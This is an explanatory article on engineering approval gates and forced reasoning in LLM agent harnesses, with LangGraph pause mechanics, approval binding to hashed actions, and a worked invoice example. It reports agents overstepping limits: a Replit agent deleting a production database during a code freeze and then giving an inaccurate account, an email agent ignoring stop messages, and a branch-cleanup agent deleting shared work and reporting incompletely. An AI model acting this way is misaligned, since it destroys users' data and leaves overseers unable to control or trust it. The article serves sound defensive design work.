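# Human approval gates and forced reasoning stages in LLM agent loops

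## The agent loop, approval gates and forced reasoning

An LLM agent is a system that works towards a user's goal by repeatedly calling a large language model (LLM). On each call, the model chooses the next step, ordinary code carries it out, and the result goes into the next call. Agents write and test software, search the web and change records in company systems. Because these actions have real effects, many builders add two compulsory steps to the cycle. A forced reasoning stage requires the model to produce reasoning before it can act or answer. An approval gate blocks a proposed action until a reviewer, traditionally a person, approves it.

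### The model proposes, the harness executes

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is everything the model receives in one call: the builder's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. Software converts this text into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. Every model has a context window, which limits the total tokens of input and output in a single call. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends the conversation history again with every call (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). If a fact is no longer in the context, the model cannot use it in the next step.

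A model acts by emitting a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the tool "shell" with the command `git branch`. The request is only text, and the model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The harness is the program that receives the request, runs it and returns the result. It also assembles the context and enforces any rules the builder has written. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and describe an agent as a model plus a harness.

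Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search, and return the results to the model. The builder's application usually sees these calls only after they have run, too late for an approval gate there to stop them, so the builder has to decide beforehand whether to enable each tool.

Most other calls pass through the harness, so rules about authority naturally belong there. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding harness designed to resist planted instructions. The harness treats every tool call as an untrusted request, because the model composes it after reading both the user's words and material that anyone might have written, such as repository files and command output. It checks authority against a record that it keeps outside the conversation and never infers it from the call.

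Existing harnesses differ widely in how much they check. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest agent that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has roughly 100 lines of code and limits only cost and the number of steps. Codex has policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox that restricts what commands can reach. An agent loop can therefore run without an approval gate, and the builder has to choose to add one. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) makes the related point that a harness update can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Evaluating an agent therefore requires knowing the versions of both the harness and the model.

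### One pass through the loop

A pass begins with perception, when the harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model then reasons, in writing or not, and acts by emitting either a tool call or a message to the user. If it emits a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the observation, which may be a result, an error, a refusal or a user's answer. Then the next pass starts. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to the agent's reply a turn, and a turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

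Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, writes the cycle as two equations:

aₜ ~ π(a | sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The state sₜ contains the goal, the accumulated context and any retrieved memory at step t. The policy π assigns a probability to each possible action in that state. The sign ~ means that the action aₜ is sampled from those probabilities, so the same state can lead to different actions on different runs. Executing the action produces an observation oₜ₊₁. The function f, which in practice is largely the harness's bookkeeping, then combines the old state, the action and the observation into the next state.

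A forced reasoning stage adds text to sₜ before the harness accepts an action, which changes the probabilities of the possible actions. An approval gate lets a reviewer block the action aₜ before it takes effect, without changing the probabilities for the current step. If the reviewer refuses, the action has no effect and the model receives the refusal as oₜ₊₁, which it can take into account on its next attempt.

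*From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a second paper by the same author, gives a generic agent loop in pseudocode. The loop checks the model's proposal against policy before executing it, and limits the number of passes so that a run can't continue forever. The router, which is part of the harness, is the rule that sends a proposal to execution, the user, a reviewer or a stop.

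An agent can make an error at any step of a long run. If a run needs all n of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. Alenezi calculates that a 95% success rate per step gives a success rate of about 36% over twenty steps. Real success rates differ because steps are not independent and an agent can often recover after receiving an error message. The estimate still helps explain why builders want checks inside the loop as well as at its end.

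### From sense-think-act to ReAct

The cycle is older than language models, and Alenezi traces it to the sense-think-act loop of classical artificial intelligence. Reactive designs used rules to map perceptions directly to actions, which made them fast but brittle when a task required looking ahead. Deliberative designs searched an explicit model of the world for a plan. They were slow, and they failed when the model didn't match the world. Belief-desire-intention architectures described an agent's internal state in terms of beliefs (its information about the world), desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Alenezi maps an LLM agent's memory to beliefs, and its adopted plans and tool calls to intentions.

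The modern form comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly studied written reasoning and action separately. *ReAct* combines them by enlarging the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action in L, called a "thought", doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. It only adds to the context, which later actions can draw on.

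They tried this on PaLM-540B, a Google model, by showing it a few human-written examples of thoughts, actions and observations. For question answering, the examples alternated thoughts and actions. For a household text game and a simulated web shop, they included only occasional thoughts, and the model chose when to write one. Both regular and optional reasoning were therefore used from the start, but the examples set the pattern and no harness enforced it.

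In the text game, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of tasks, against 45% for the best prompt that used the same examples without the thoughts. In the shop, the success rates were 40% with thoughts and 30.1% without. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, ReAct scored slightly below reasoning with no actions (27.4 against 29.4). The model tested is long obsolete, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance in the text game to the close similarity between the examples and the test tasks, not to the interleaving of thought and action. Even so, Barbaste and colleagues find that the same loop underlies most current agent architectures. Separate evidence addresses whether forced reasoning improves the results of current models.

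ReAct had no approval gate and little need for one, because Yao and colleagues confined their experiments to Wikipedia and a mock shop in which the model could not buy anything. They warned that connecting a model to a wider environment could lead to harmful actions, and working agents now have such connections. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes one such agent, an open-source system called OpenDev. It adds optional thinking and self-critique phases before the action phase, and an approval system with manual, semi-automatic and automatic levels before execution.

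### Too little thought, too little authority

Forced reasoning is meant to stop an agent from acting on too little thought, while an approval gate is meant to stop it from acting without authority. The two faults can look alike from outside, but they have different causes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes permissions in the company's coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may misjudge how far the effects reach, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It may understand the goal but pursue it too eagerly, for example by using a credential it happened to find. Instructions planted in a file or web page may redirect it. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic reported that it was not seeing this in practice at the time.

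Written reasoning is most likely to help when the model would otherwise misjudge a situation. A model that must state who owns a resource may find that its context doesn't contain the answer, and look it up. Reasoning is less likely to prevent an overeager action, because the action looks like sensible problem-solving even though it exceeds what the user authorised. More reasoning might only produce a better argument for taking it. Planted instructions are in the same context as the reasoning, so they can influence both the reasoning and the action that follows.

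An approval gate can stop a dangerous action whatever caused it, but only if the reviewer recognises the danger. That is a demanding condition, and how well people meet it is an empirical question. A gate also doesn't directly improve the requests that reach it, so an error-prone model behind a strict gate will still produce a stream of bad requests that reviewers have to read.

The harness has to enforce both the approval gate and the reasoning stage. A prompt-only gate tells the model to ask for approval before acting, but nothing in the harness enforces it. The model may not follow the instruction, and the instruction may not stay in the context. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that early instructions can get lost when the harness condenses a long conversation to fit the context window. Telling the model to "think carefully before you act" doesn't guarantee reasoning either.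 The reasoning stage becomes compulsory when the harness accepts no action until the reasoning exists.

The reviewer at an approval gate can be a model instead of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode since 14 August 2026, unless the user had set another default.

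### Asking, seeking permission and reporting

An agent may message its user to ask a clarifying question, request permission, or report what it has already done, and designs go wrong when one is treated as another. The answer to a clarifying question gives the model information about what the user wants, so it can make a better proposal. The answer to a permission request determines whether the harness may execute a particular action.

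These are easy to confuse because they can all appear as messages on the same screen. Questions and permission requests can also share a mechanism. Anthropic's guide to handling user input describes a single callback, a function that the builder supplies and the harness calls. It runs when the model requests a tool that nothing has yet approved, and also when the model produces a clarifying question. In both cases, execution pauses until an answer arrives. When a turn ends normally, the agent has finished and waits for the next message, though Bolin notes that its closing message may be a follow-up question.

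Clarifying a request is different from authorising an action. If a user replies "anything from last year" when asked which branches are old, that explains a word but does not authorise the agent to delete a colleague's work. Clicking "approve" also does not prove that the command matches what the user had in mind. An agent can report an action instead of asking permission only where the user can undo it. Anthropic's coding agent saves a copy of a file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but these copies do not protect databases, deployments and other remote systems.

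### A request to clean up old branches

Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent deleted remote git branches after misinterpreting an instruction. Git is a version-control system, a branch is a separate line of work within a project, and remote branches are stored on a server, typically one that a whole team shares. In an example that Anthropic adapted from the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, constructed a pattern to match some of them and issued a delete. The table adds invented details to that example and assumes a harness with no compulsory step.

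| Pass | The model proposes | The harness does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List all branches on the server with the date of the last change | Runs the command | Forty names and dates |
| 2 | Select the names that begin with "feature/" and have had no change for ninety days | Runs the filter | Fourteen names, among them a colleague's paused project |
| 3 | Delete those fourteen branches from the server | Runs the command | Fourteen confirmations |
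| 4 | Tell the user: "I removed 14 old branches." | Shows the message and ends the turn | Nothing until the user writes again |

Every command in this run worked, so the model saw no error message that might have prompted it to stop. Anthropic attributes the original incident to overeagerness, but the tool calls would look the same if the model had misinterpreted an instruction, which would fit Anthropic's category of honest mistakes.

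The earliest point for a compulsory step is before pass 1. The request doesn't specify whether the user means local or remote branches, or what counts as old, and a clarifying question would settle both. But listing branches is harmless, so the agent could also list them first and ask a better question after pass 1, such as whether to leave alone the forty branches on the team's server.

A forced reasoning stage fits between passes 2 and 3. The model would have to compare the fourteen names with the user's sentence and state what it knows about each. The list contains only names and dates, not who owns the work or whether anyone still needs it. Writing this down might lead the model to run another search or ask the user. But the model might also conclude that ninety days of inactivity is proof enough, and in that case a reasoning stage alone would not stop the deletion.

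At pass 3, an approval gate would hold the command and show the user the fourteen names and the server. The gate has to examine the command itself, because if the listing and the deletion both go through the same shell tool, a rule based only on the tool's name will stop both or neither. Anthropic's reasons for blocking this deletion are that the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. (A colleague who still had a copy could restore a branch, but the agent can't count on that.) Under Anthropic's rule, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. That covers the server, the pattern and the deletion, since the user chose only a clean-up.

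By pass 4, the agent only has to write its report. The report is accurate but leaves out that the branches were on the server, the one detail that would have alarmed the user. The user may first learn this from the colleague whose project has disappeared.

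## Building the routes, pauses and restarts

To stop the branch deletion at pass 3, the harness has to test every proposal before running it. It also has to be able to wait at that point, perhaps for days, without losing its place in the run.

### A graph with a router

Developers often write such a loop as a graph. Each stage is a node, a function that reads the saved state of the run and returns changes to it. Edges connect the nodes, and a conditional edge runs a function that picks the next node. LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, works this way. LangChain's *Interrupts*, a guide to pausing these graphs, includes a basic agent with two nodes, one that calls the model and one that runs tools. After each model call, a function checks the model's latest message for a tool call. If there is one, the run goes to the tool node and then back to the model. Otherwise the run ends.

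That function is already a router, but it sends every tool call straight to execution. With clarifying questions and an approval gate, the router needs five routes:

```
route(proposal, state):
    if forbidden(proposal, state):         return REFUSE
    if unclear(proposal, state):           return ASK_USER
    if needs_approval(proposal, state)
       and not approved(proposal, state):  return SEEK_APPROVAL
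    if proposal is a tool call:            return EXECUTE
    return FINISHED
```

The order matters. The test for forbidden actions comes first because the user's consent shouldn't unlock something the builder has ruled out, and asking about it would waste the user's attention. Clarification comes before approval because the answer may change the action. Suppose the user approves the deletion of fourteen branches and only then explains that "old" means two years. The approval now covers a list that nobody wants. (How a harness can tell that a request is unclear, and which actions need approval, are harder questions than where to put the tests.)

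The third test checks for a valid approval on record. When the user says yes, the graph records the approval and returns to the router instead of jumping to execution, so all the tests run again on the action in its current form. A closing message contains no tool call and normally falls through to the last line. If the model emits several tool calls at once, the router has to test each one.

Any tool call that the first three tests miss goes to execution, so `needs_approval` should return true for every action that the harness doesn't recognise as safe. This default can cause many approval prompts. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes a prototype that applies it to shell commands. When run on 28,798 examples of ordinary use, the prototype marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, mostly because the tool wasn't on its trusted list. On a separate catalogue of 1,330 ways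 to misuse common Unix tools, it let 10.0% through without a prompt, all of which used trusted tools. Adding more tools to the trusted list would reduce the number of prompts but let more misuse through.

Some checks belong outside the router. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* check whether the program can interpret the request's fields and whether the things the request refers to exist, before applying policy or seeking approval. A proposal to publish grades for an unknown course fails the second check. The harness can return these failures to the model as errors without involving a person. Before each model call, it should also check for a stop command and whether the loop has reached its limit on passes, so that neither check depends on what the model proposes.

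### Closing the other paths

The router belongs after the model has proposed an action and before the executor runs it, which *PROVISO* (2026) calls the "commitment point". The model should have no means of executing an action that the router hasn't passed. This is a weaker version of a general rule that *Never the Number* (2026) gives for systems that act: a component that can fabricate may influence which action the system proposes, but "may never influence which action is executed". Taken literally, that rule is too strong for an agent loop, because the harness does run what the model proposes.

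Actions can bypass the router if there is a second path to execution. A helper agent may have its own loop and tools. Retry code may call a service directly after an error. The agent may write a script that passes the router as a harmless file edit, and a scheduler may run it that night. UT Austin gives the example of a grading program that calls the university's course system from its own code. Because this isn't a tool call, the harness's permission rules don't apply. The operating system can restrict what the program accesses, but it can't check whether a grade is correct.

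The most dependable way to close these paths is to give only the executor the credentials for consequential actions. A script that bypasses the router then has no password for the production database. Weng calls the requirement that every consequential action pass through the checking component "total mediation", and says his prototype assumes it but doesn't implement it. In a real system, implementing it is likely to be most of the work.

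### Two gates made of words

A prompt-only gate leaves all these paths open and relies on the model to stop itself. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 had some form of runtime approval. Fourteen let users write policies, but these were typically plain-language instructions that the model has to interpret and follow, which the researchers compare to asking the agent to promise to behave.

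In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr. According to UT Austin, this happened on the ninth day of an eleven-day project, after Lemkin had repeatedly declared a code freeze. The agent's command erased records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also failed to follow an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". This approval gate existed only in the prompt, so nothing in the harness held the command for approval when the model didn't follow the instruction.

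The agent's own account was unreliable. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent first told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, though he was able to recover the data. It also wrote that it had "panicked", but an explanation that a model generates after the event is poor evidence of why it ran the command. UT Austin recommends that the harness keep a receipt for every external effect, recording the approval, the predicted effect and the observed effect, and check the receipt against the real system.

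Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to access settings that let a development task write to production. UT Austin notes that one credential gave access to both databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Separating the databases protects live data better than an approval gate, because the agent can't reach that data even if a reviewer approves the wrong command.

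In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The model may later have lost this instruction. Her posts and screenshots, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, show the agent continuing to run commands after she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 PM.

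Yue says her real inbox was so large that the harness condensed the conversation and lost her instruction. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her account is the main evidence, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the case as one she reported. There may also have been another cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

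Under either explanation, an enforced gate would have held the deletions for approval, because the harness would have kept the rule outside the context. The stop messages had the same weakness as the original instruction, since they only added text to the conversation. A stop command should act on the harness directly. Success in a short test, such as the one on the small inbox, proves little about a prompt-only gate, because the harness doesn't condense a conversation that short.

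### A pause in LangGraph, step by step

An enforced gate has to suspend the run while a person decides. LangGraph does this with a function called `interrupt()`, which a builder can place anywhere in a node. For the branch deletion, a pause would work like this:

1. The approval node calls `interrupt()` with the details the reviewer needs: the command, the fourteen names and the server.
2. `interrupt()` raises an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. LangGraph catches it and saves a checkpoint, which is the state of the paused run, under an identifier called a thread ID.
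3. The application receives the details and shows them to the user.
4. The graph waits. LangGraph sets no time limit of its own.
5. When the user answers, the application calls the graph again with the answer and the same thread ID. A new thread ID would start a fresh run with an empty state.
6. LangGraph loads the checkpoint and runs the approval node again from its first line. This time `interrupt()` returns the user's answer, and the node carries on.

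Whether a pause survives a restart depends on where its checkpoint is stored. LangGraph can keep checkpoints in memory, which is enough for a demonstration, but the program loses them when it exits, so LangChain recommends a database for production. LangGraph can also pause at fixed breakpoints before or after a named node, though LangChain advises using these only for debugging. Unlike a fixed breakpoint, a call to `interrupt()` can depend on what the model has proposed.

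`interrupt()` pauses a LangGraph run by raising an exception. If the surrounding code catches every exception, LangGraph never receives this one and the run doesn't pause. If the deletion comes later in the same node, it could then run without anyone having seen it. A test of the gate should therefore confirm that the run stops.

The answer also needs checking. In LangChain's basic approval example, the node proceeds if Python treats the answer as true, which it does for any non-empty text, including the word "no". LangGraph lets the builder attach a typed schema to the request, such as a yes-or-no field and an optional note, and rejects answers that don't fit. Without a schema, LangGraph accepts whatever the application sends.

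### The node that runs twice

The main pitfall is in step 6. When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the node from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it paused, so anything the node did before the pause happens again. LangChain's example is a node that writes "pending approval" to an audit log and then asks for approval, so each resume adds another entry. Duplicate log entries are a nuisance, but a node that charged a card before pausing would charge the customer twice.

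The trap is easy to miss when the pause is inside a tool. LangChain's example is an email tool that asks for approval and sends the message only after the user agrees. In the accompanying agent, one node runs all the tool calls in a model's message in turn. Suppose the model proposes two emails at once. The user approves the first, the node sends it, and the second call pauses the graph. When the user approves the second, the node restarts from the beginning. LangGraph supplies the saved approval to the first call, which sends the first email again.

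Putting the pause first prevents repeated work when a node has only one pause. If it has two, any work between them runs again when the second answer arrives. It is safer to put the approval in its own node and the action in the next one. LangGraph then reruns only the approval node when the answer arrives, and runs the action once. Nested graphs need the same care, because resuming after a pause in an inner graph also restarts the outer node that called it.

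Separate nodes don't cover every failure. The program may crash after a payment service has taken the money but before LangGraph has saved the result, and the restarted node will then pay again. Making the action idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect, prevents this. Setting a record's status to "pending" is idempotent, while adding a new record isn't. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller sends with the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of charging again.

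The three remedies fit together in three nodes:

```
prepare(state):
    return {action: freeze(state.proposal), key: new_unique_id()}

approve(state):
    answer = interrupt(display(state.action))
    return {answer: answer}

execute(state):
    result = service.run(state.action, idempotency_key = state.key)
    return {result: result}
```

The graph goes from `approve` back to the router, which allows `execute` only if the answer was yes. `prepare` has to create the key, because if `execute` did, every restart would produce a new key and the service would treat the repeated request as a new payment.

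### Several requests, edited answers and long waits

When a graph runs branches in parallel, two of them may pause at the same time. LangGraph gives each pause an ID, and the application can resume both with a list that matches each ID to an answer. The buttons on the user's screen have to carry those IDs too, because if the application matches answers by the order they arrive, a "yes" meant for a test database could release a change to the live one. When a single node contains several pauses, LangGraph matches answers to them by order, so if the node skips a pause when it reruns, an answer can go to the wrong question. This is another reason to put only one pause in each node.

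A reviewer may want to correct an action before approving it. LangChain's email tool allows this by letting the reviewer's answer replace the model's recipient, subject or body. The edited email is a new proposal, so the harness should send it through the router again. A reviewer fixing a spelling mistake might introduce a forbidden recipient without noticing. The observation should also state what the tool sent, or the model will continue as if its original draft had been sent.

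How long the harness can wait depends on where it stores the run's state. A callback that blocks the program works while someone is at the keyboard, but it ties up the process. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* compares three other mechanisms. A tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, can ask for input in the middle of a request and usually waits minutes for it. An approval request inside model-written code can wait until an expiry the builder sets. A durable workflow saves its state and can wait for months or years with no agent running.

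In Cloudflare's expense claim example, which uses the workflow, the agent schedules a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after twenty-four, checking each time that the claim is still waiting. If no one answers within seven days, the program reports an error and stops. UT Austin states the underlying rule that the harness must never treat an operator's unavailability as permission.

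How long a run may wait for an answer is separate from how long that answer stays valid. A request can reasonably sit in a queue for a week, but an approval given last Monday may refer to conditions that no longer hold.

### Binding the approval to one action

Approval binding guarantees that the harness executes exactly the action it showed the reviewer and the reviewer approved. Without it, an approval may cover a tool, a session or a vague description, and the arguments can change afterwards. The usual method is to freeze the proposed action and compute its hash, a short string that in practice changes completely if even one digit of the action changes. The harness must first write the action in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, because otherwise two identical payments could give different hashes.

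In UT Austin's version, the approval record contains the hash, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry fifteen minutes later and a single-use random number. Just before execution, the harness checks the expiry, compares the stored hash with the current action's and marks the number as used. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar gate that checks the call, its protected fields and its effect against one action, then marks the permission as used in a ledger so that a second process can't reuse it. A single-use approval still needs the idempotency key. If the program crashes after marking the approval as used, the harness has to find out whether the payment went through, and the key makes it safe to repeat the request.

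Frameworks don't necessarily provide this binding. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten agent runtimes and could measure the binding in eight. In four of those, the action could change between approval and execution, for example through the code that resumes the run or an edit to the stored history. A builder should therefore test for this by changing an argument after approval and checking that the harness refuses to run the changed action.

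An exact hash helps little if the reviewer saw something else. An agent that summarises its own command may leave out the detail that matters, as the branch agent did in its report. Weng calls the required property "consent integrity" and gives it four conditions. A trusted component must produce the display from the real action, and the display must include the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and what the action will destroy. The agent must not be able to alter the display or answer the request, and no other action may run under that consent. Attackers can also target approvals, which is another reason for the harness to write the display itself.

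Weng's prototype uses a hash to bind each approval to a specific action, and it blocked all three attempts to run a different action under an existing approval. He describes this as a demonstration of correctness, not an empirical finding. The test doesn't rule out that a real agent could bypass the hash comparison.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's action is often only a click, and its meaning depends on the form behind the button. The system reads the payee, amount and destination from the form the browser is about to submit, ignoring the button's label and the model's summary. It shows these details on a card outside the web page, with "Deny" as the default. When the request leaves the browser, the system compares its payee and amount with the approved ones. If either has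 changed, it cancels the request and shows a new card.

In their tests, agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card in place, and the card wrongly blocked none. But a script played the user, so the results are evidence about the mechanism but don't show whether a person would read the card.

Their comparison ignores spaces and capitalization in the payee's name and matches amounts by their digits, so a change of format doesn't trigger a new request. However, stripping everything except the digits would make 50.00 and 5000 the same amount.

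### A payment whose amount changes

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a printer's invoice. The model proposes the tool call `pay_invoice(883)`, which doesn't include the amount. After the user approves, the supplier adds a delivery charge.

| Time | Event | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The model proposes `pay_invoice(883)` | Looks up the invoice: £1,240.00 to Harlow Print, account ending 4417 |
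| 14:01 | The router finds that the payment needs approval | Freezes and hashes the payee, account, amount and invoice number, shows them to the user and saves a checkpoint |
| 14:06 | The user approves | Records the hash, the user's identity and an expiry of 14:21 |
| 14:07 | The supplier reissues the invoice at £1,420.00 | Nothing, because the run hasn't resumed |
| 14:08 | The run resumes | Looks up the invoice again, finds a different hash, pays nothing and cancels the approval |
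| 14:09 | The harness needs a new approval | Shows the old amount and the new one |
| 14:12 | The user approves £1,420.00 | Looks up the invoice once more, marks the approval as used and pays with an idempotency key |

If the harness had hashed only the tool call, the hash would still have matched at 14:08, because the call was still `pay_invoice(883)`. An extra £180 would have left the account under a technically valid approval. The harness has to bind the approval to the effect of the call, which means looking up whatever the arguments refer to.

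An approved tool call can have a different effect by the time it runs if a mailing list has gained members, a database query now matches more rows or a default value has changed. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this failure "stale consent", and it can happen without an attacker or a faulty model. Across 1,377 proposals by real models in four simulated settings, approval of the tool, session or arguments led to an unsafe, broader effect in 7.8% of cases. The paper's EffectGuard system tries out a risky action without committing it, asks the user to approve the resulting effect and checks that effect again immediately before execution. It allowed no unsafe broadening in these tests. The settings were built to study changing state, so 7.8% isn't an estimate of how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

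A tool that takes an explicit amount helps, since `pay("Harlow Print", 1240.00)` can't pay out £1,420. It would underpay the reissued invoice, though, so the harness should still check the total. In the same experiments, approving fully resolved arguments was possible in only 49.0% of cases. Even a check just before execution leaves time for something to change, so the safest course is to send the approved amount to the payment service as a limit that the service enforces.

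The builder also has to decide which changes to an approved action require a new approval. European payment rules are strict about this. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code that authorises a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. Even a lower amount therefore needs a new approval. EffectGuard is less strict and only checks that the final effect stays within the approved one, so it should allow an email to be sent after a recipient is removed. Refusing to proceed after any change was also safe in the experiments, but it blocked harmless cases. For the invoice, a new amount, payee or account should trigger another request, but a spelling correction in the description need not.

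Exact binding treats each action separately, so it can miss problems that appear only across a sequence. If the user has set a monthly limit of £2,000, three payments of £900 can each receive a valid approval and together exceed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this objection to per-action approval and proposes a ledger that shows the reviewer what the pending action would complete. For a spending limit, the harness can keep a running total, and the router's first test can check that total before the third payment reaches a reviewer.

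### When the answer is no

A refusal goes back to the model as an observation. In LangChain's email example, the text is "Email cancelled by user". This closes the tool call but doesn't show whether the recipient, the wording or the whole idea was wrong, so the model might reasonably retry with a different subject line. Cloudflare's function for rejecting a workflow takes a reason. A reason such as "Don't delete anything on the server; I meant my local branches" gives the model enough information to make a better proposal.

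When the harness itself blocks an action, it can give the model more information. UT Austin recommends returning the type of failure, the state the harness observed and a proposed next action, prepared but not executed. For the invoice, the harness would report that the amount had changed and return the new total and a draft payment that still needs approval.

The harness also needs a rule for whether a rejected attempt stays in the context. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes ACCORD, a system by Jiang and colleagues. ACCORD withholds any action that calls a sensitive function while a second agent, running on the same model, looks for evidence. If the second agent rejects the action, the harness replaces the attempt in the first agent's history with the evidence and lets the first agent draft again. This keeps the context short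 and removes a bad example that the model might copy. The harness should still log the original attempt for anyone investigating the run.

A model that receives a refusal may propose nearly the same action again, such as deleting thirteen branches instead of fourteen or using a different tool. A record of the refused action's hash wouldn't catch either change. Approvals should be as narrow as possible, but refusals need to cover more, for example any deletion on that server for the rest of the run. The harness can store the refusal in its state and have the router check it first, so the user doesn't have to refuse each variation.

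The loop should also count refusals and stop the run after a small number, so that an agent can't keep asking until a tired user clicks "approve". The user can then decide what happens next. Claude Code's auto mode has limits of this kind. Kodathala and colleagues recommend limiting the rate of requests and the number pending, merging duplicates, and locking out an agent after repeated denials. They could measure this in seven runtimes, and none limited a flood of approval requests within a run, so a builder will probably have to add the counter.

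## Sending unclear requests back to the user

The router's second test sends unclear requests back to the user. The builder has to decide what counts as unclear, when a question is worth interrupting the user, and how the harness will detect such requests.

### Four kinds of unclear request

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context don't determine a single sequence of actions. The same words can therefore be clear in one project and unclear in another. "Clean up old branches" is clear if all the branches are on the user's own computer and the project's rules define "old" as ninety days without a change. On a shared project, it can be unclear in four ways, each needing a different question.

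| Kind | In the branch request | A question that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | "Old" has no number attached | "How many days without a change make a branch old?" |
| Several matching targets | "Branches" could mean those on the user's computer or those on the team's server | "Only the branches on your computer, or the server's too?" |
| Conflicting instructions | The user wants to delete everything idle for ninety days, but the project's rules keep release branches for two years | "Should I keep the release branches, as the project's rules require?" |
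| Unstated limit on scope | The user assumes that the agent will leave colleagues' work alone and doesn't mention it | "Five of these fourteen belong to other people. Should I leave them?" |

The agent should look for an answer before asking the user, since the project's files may define "old" or name each branch's owner. Some gaps will remain however capable the model is, because it can't recover information that isn't there. Wang and colleagues point out that an action can look relevant to the task and still cross a boundary the user never stated.

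Unstated limits are the hardest of the four to detect. The delete command has a value for every argument and no instructions conflict, so the request looks complete.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose that the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, that a wrong guess costs C, and that a question costs q, all measured in minutes of people's time. Acting on the guess has an expected cost of p × C. Asking costs q, if the answer removes all doubt. The agent should therefore ask when

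p × C > q

If an agent's guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess would take 120 minutes to repair, guessing leads to an average of 12 minutes of repair work. A question takes the user 2 minutes, so the agent should ask. It should ask even if the chance of error is only 2%, because the break-even point is 2/120, or about 1.7%.

If a wrong guess would waste only 1 minute, the same 10% chance of being wrong gives an expected loss of 0.1 minutes, and the agent should act. It should act however unsure it is, because even a guess that is certain to be wrong would waste less time than asking.

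An agent can act on a guess and tell the user it is doing so. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies research agents' responses to unclear requests as asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, or showing no sign of having recognised the problem. When mistakes would do little harm, stating the assumption is usually the best choice, because the user can correct it after seeing the result.

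The simple rule assumes that the user knows the answer and that the agent interprets it correctly. If the guess could still be wrong with probability p′ after the answer, the test becomes

(p − p′) × C > q

In the two-hour example, an answer that cuts the risk from 10% to 5% saves 6 minutes on average and is still worth asking for. If the user doesn't know who owns a branch, p′ equals p and asking wastes time.

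C also has to include losses to other people. A user who loses nothing when the agent deletes a colleague's branch isn't the right person to set the value of that loss, and some losses can't sensibly be measured in minutes. For those, the builder should require a question or an approval regardless of the estimate.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general version. The agent holds a belief b, which assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. V(b) is the expected value of the best action under that belief. A possible answer y would change the belief to b_y, so the value of a question is

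VoI = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The sum runs over the possible answers. The agent subtracts the time each question takes from its value and asks the question with the highest result. If no result is positive, it acts without asking. In the two-hour example, V(b) is −12 minutes and a decisive answer raises it to 0, so the question is worth 12 minutes.

This version also shows that some uncertainty isn't worth resolving. If no branch has been idle for between 90 and 120 days, both limits produce the same list, so the agent doesn't need to know which one the user prefers.

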